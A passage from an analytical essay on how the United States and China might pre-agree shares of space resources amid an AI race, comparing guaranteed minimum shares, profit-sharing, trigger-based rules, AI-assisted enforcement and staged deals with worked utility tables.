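The two powers could instead let the race decide most of the division and promise the loser a minimum. Moorhouse mentions such minimums only in passing, but his model can show how widely rivals would accept one. The table extends his model to a rule under which the winner gives the loser a fixed share of the 10,000 units.

| Share guaranteed to the loser | Highest chance of winning at which a power signs, log utility | The same, square-root utility |
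|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 5% | 99% | 89% |
| 10% | 98% | 86% |
| 25% | 96% | 79% |
| 50% | 92% | 70% |

A small guaranteed minimum share appeals even to a party that is very likely to win. With a 5% minimum, the winner gives up resources it would hardly miss, while the loser gets 50 times what it controls today (500 units) instead of one unit.

A guaranteed minimum share for the loser also works better when governments are overconfident, because it can be agreed without specifying who will lose. If two governments are each 90% sure of winning, each expects the other to receive the minimum. With square-root utility, no fixed division would satisfy both, but both would accept a minimum of 1%.

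Extending the guarantee to every country is harder. Suppose the winner put a tenth of the resources into a pool for the whole world, divided by population. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so it would get about 42 units if it lost. With log utility, it would still sign if its chance of winning were as high as 97%, but with square-root utility it would refuse if that chance were above about 53%. Most of the pool would go to other countries, and the United States could insure itself while giving up less by exchanging promises with China alone.

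### Sharing profits

In a commentary for RAND, Ligor and Matthews propose sharing profits from mining through a body like the International Seabed Authority, after the first movers have recovered their costs. Each country would write its own regulations to implement the rules, so the leading country would police its own companies.

The plan does little to help when one side is already expected to win. American firms would expect to pay most of the money, just as the likely seabed miners did. A promise to developing countries also would not insure the United States and China against losing to each other. The plan could do that only if the losing great power also received a share.

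Scepticism about AI might make profit-sharing easier to agree on. Officials who expect a modest space mining industry will judge a royalty of a few per cent by its effect on that industry, but the same rate would still apply if expansion into space made the industry enormous. Under the seabed convention, coastal states must pay up to 7% of the value of their production on the outer continental shelf, though none has yet had to. A 7% share of nearly everything beyond Earth would be worth more to a loser than a 5% minimum.

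An agreement to share profits could pay nothing for as long as a business reinvests all its output. For example, a lunar factory that used all its output to build more factories, doubling in size every year, would never declare a profit. After ten years it would be about a thousand times larger and would have paid nothing. Its owners would start to owe money only when it stopped growing, and by then nobody might be able to collect. A charge on production would avoid this problem, and so would a stake in the factories, which would grow as they did.

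### Rules that start at a trigger

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that governments could agree to rules that take effect only if an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. He thinks the relevant parties ignore proposals on space governance because they see very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years as extremely unlikely. A government that believes this can sign without giving up anything it expects to use, and today's space companies can carry on as before.

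His rules would restrict the seizure of resources and delay expansion, but they would not assign shares. If governments used a trigger for a share agreement, they would have to fix the shares when they signed. The Moon Agreement postponed that step, so the shares would have been set too late to serve as insurance.

A trigger doesn't hide which country is most likely to lead. If the United States expects to own most of the space economy when the 1% trigger is reached, it knows that the rules will mainly restrict American companies. It may still accept a guaranteed minimum on those terms, but the trigger doesn't make the agreement more attractive to a government that already expects the space economy to grow that much.

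An intelligence explosion would be a hard trigger to verify because it would begin inside a few companies' computers, and the leading company would know first and could deny it. Factories in space would be harder to hide, but the size of the space economy is a poor measure of them. The Space Foundation's *The Space Report* (2025) put the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, already more than 0.5% of world output, but most of that was satellite services, ground equipment and government budgets. Negotiators would need a narrower measure, such as the energy that industry uses beyond Earth orbit.

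The 1% threshold could also rise, because it depends on the size of Earth's economy. If AI made that economy ten times larger, the rules would not start until the space economy equalled a tenth of today's world output. Off-world industry might then grow quickly. If it doubled every year from then on while Earth's economy stood still, it would overtake Earth's in less than seven years.

MacAskill's other idea might help countries with no chance of leading. New space laws could bar anyone from travelling beyond the solar system, or claiming anything there, without international agreement. He expects little resistance to such a clause today. Every country whose consent was required would then have something to trade, and most of them otherwise have nothing. A leading country could still ignore the clause, but only by breaking its own law.

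### Holding a leader to the deal

Each of these deals eventually requires a leader to hand over, or leave alone, something it could take. Suppose a signatory that tries to seize everything gets all 10,000 units if it succeeds and one unit if it fails. With equal shares and square-root utility, either side would try once its chance of success passed 70%. Giving the stronger side a larger share reduces its incentive to break the deal but increases the weaker side's. If the United States held three-quarters, it would wait until its chance passed 86%, but China, with only a quarter, would try at about 50%.

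Moorhouse's first remedy, in his essay for Forethought, is balanced growth. Each power expands only as fast as the other and retaliates against small violations before they grow. This can work if each side can observe what the other has, if no single violation can settle the contest, and if both care enough about the future. The two powers might have to stay vulnerable on purpose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missile defences in 1972.

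The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a plan the group presents as a recommendation and not a forecast, relies on a similar balance. Under the plan, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres, raise the permitted level of AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China would accept partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

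A tie is less attractive to the side more likely to win. If a tie means equal shares, an American government with an 80% chance of winning would accept it if it had log utility but refuse it if it had square-root utility. The plan avoids this problem by assuming that the American government makes only good decisions.

Small differences in growth rates could also upset the balance. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. Inspectors might also miss some chips. By the plan's estimate, the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That is reassuring for a ten-year treaty, but much less so for an agreement to divide the stars,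 which would have to last far longer.

Moorhouse's second remedy is to let AI systems carry out the commitments. A power could put its retaliation under the control of a system that would punish any violation in proportion, even after its leaders had lost the will to do so. It could also give a system the means to damage the power's own side if that power broke the deal. But each power would have to verify what the other's system would do, and a government that can hide a weapons programme might also be able to hide an override.

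The third is joint enforcement. The two powers could build a shared military force, run by AI and strong enough to deter either of them. The usual objection to such a force, as to a world police, is that whoever captured it would control everything. Moorhouse replies that a system designed by both sides could in principle be tamper-proof. The powers could also merge some functions until neither could easily break away, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency.

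Distance makes enforcement harder outside the solar system, because news of a violation might take years to arrive, or millions of years from another galaxy. The space supplement to *AI 2040* suggests that every probe sent to another star might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop the colony from seizing resources belonging to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which quotes the proposal, supports the idea but warns that the first version of the rules might be bad and impossible to change, and that a flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen would endanger every colony at once. Its authors would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the systems would enforce only a narrow code.

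These remedies share a timing problem. The argument recommends signing before anyone leads, but the AI systems that might enforce the deal don't exist yet, so negotiators can't test them. The forum essay *on owning galaxies* goes further and treats the belief that property rights will survive superintelligence as a failure of imagination. If that is right, careful drafting will not help. Otherwise, the powers could still sign early and make the larger transfers conditional on working inspection, though any power that pulled ahead would then have a reason to obstruct inspection.

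### Deciding before anyone understands the prize

A deal that the powers can enforce forever is dangerous if its terms are foolish. The forum post *carving up the future* warns that groups in power may decide the long-term future very quickly, based on poor knowledge and outdated moral ideas, long before anyone launches a self-replicating probe.

Moorhouse would let the parties undo some bad bargains. Courts already release people from contracts that are grossly unfair, signed under duress or based on a mistake, but not for poor judgement alone. He thinks deals about the distant future might need broader grounds for release. An arbiter could cancel a deal if one side had seriously misjudged it, given what that side could have known when it signed.

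A leader would have a strong incentive to claim misjudgement, for instance by saying that it had underestimated its own AI programme. The arbiter would then have to decide whether the leader had made a foolish decision or had sensibly protected itself against a risk that did not materialise. If the arbiter were an AI model, the leader might well have built it. The parties would do better to choose the arbiter, and write down their estimates and reasons, before either knew who would benefit from a cancellation.

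Moorhouse proposes his other safeguard, the 10% cap on stakes, for individuals. Applied to states, it would turn a share agreement into a guaranteed minimum for the loser. The winner could promise the loser at most a tenth of what it ended up with and would keep the rest.

A guaranteed minimum share of 10% would preserve much of the insurance that equal shares provide. At even odds with log utility, it is worth as much to each power as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 5,000 for equal shares and 100 for the race. With square-root utility, the figures are 4,000, 5,000 and 2,550. A loser values the first resources it receives most, so governments could leave most of space undecided and still avoid the worst of the risk.

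The parties could also settle who owns the resources and decide how to use them once they know more. Moorhouse notes that a deal might include restrictions on building weapons or causing serious harm. These restrictions would matter if one of the owners were a dictatorship, since a permanent share would otherwise leave it free to do these things indefinitely.

### Deals in stages

A deal that expires is easier to sign than a permanent one. Moorhouse describes a first agreement covering only resources that are likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. Sceptical officials would find the resources it covers more familiar. Overconfident officials would like it too, because each side would expect to be in a stronger position when talks resumed.

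In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives the example of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. He argues that the temporary terms helped to bring in countries other than the United States. Those countries could reasonably hope to catch up, and the United States did lose its majority of the votes under the permanent terms. A follower in an AI race, however, might expect to fall further behind, and a second round of talks would then be a threat to it.

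According to *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the space supplement to *AI 2040* raises the possibility of distributing 10% of space resources at first, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. The supplement also considers a waiting period before people may sell their claims. It raises the concern that if people expect bargaining power to determine the shares, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of reducing its risks.

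The timing differs from Moorhouse's. In the scenario that Astral Codex Ten summarises, governments work out the future of space after 2040, with the help of superintelligence, when they would understand much better what they were dividing. But until then, the rivals' only insurance would be the enforced tie, and Alexander acknowledges that such arrangements decay. The United States and Russia let their last nuclear arms treaty expire in 2026, after Russia suspended it in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

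An agreement that leaves some shares to be decided in later rounds also needs to protect those rounds from whoever is strongest at the time. The critic on LessWrong would assign the first thousand light-years now and leave each further shell to a future competition or civic process. A commenter replied that people might win those rounds by cloning themselves. States could similarly gain larger shares by creating digital copies of people, if the rules allotted shares by population and counted the copies as people.

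The main drawback of reopening a deal is that the parties lose insurance. Suppose the two powers start at even odds with equal shares. The deal lapses later, when one of them has become the favourite, and they then divide the new surplus equally. The table uses Moorhouse's prizes and log utility, and the calculations are new.

| Favourite's chance when the terms reopen | Favourite's new share | Other side's new share | Sure amount worth as much to each today |
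|---|---|---|---|
| Terms never reopen | 50% | 50% | 5,000 units |
| 90% | 70% | 30% | 4,587 |
| 99% | 96% | 4% | 2,052 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 679 |

A review does little damage while the race is still open, but it destroys most of the value if it comes when the race is nearly over, because the weaker side then has almost nothing to bargain with. Nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so nobody can say whether the powers would be in the second row or the last after 20 years. Moorhouse adds that both sides might race for position as the review date approached, and that the original deal might collapse before it expired.

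Much of this loss depends on what happens if the review fails. The table assumes that the old terms lapse and each side is free to race. If the old terms continued until both sides agreed to replace them, the weaker power could refuse a worse share. The Antarctic Treaty works roughly this way, and it stayed in force after its review date arrived. A favourite would be less willing to sign such a deal than one with an expiry date, because it couldn't count on using its strength later.

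Rivals could also make only part of a deal permanent, such as a 10% minimum share, and review the rest every 20 years. At even odds with log utility, that would be worth at least 3,000 units to each power, even if the winner took the remaining 90% at the first review. The permanent part would be small enough to limit regret, but the loser would still depend on the winner to hand over a tenth of everything.
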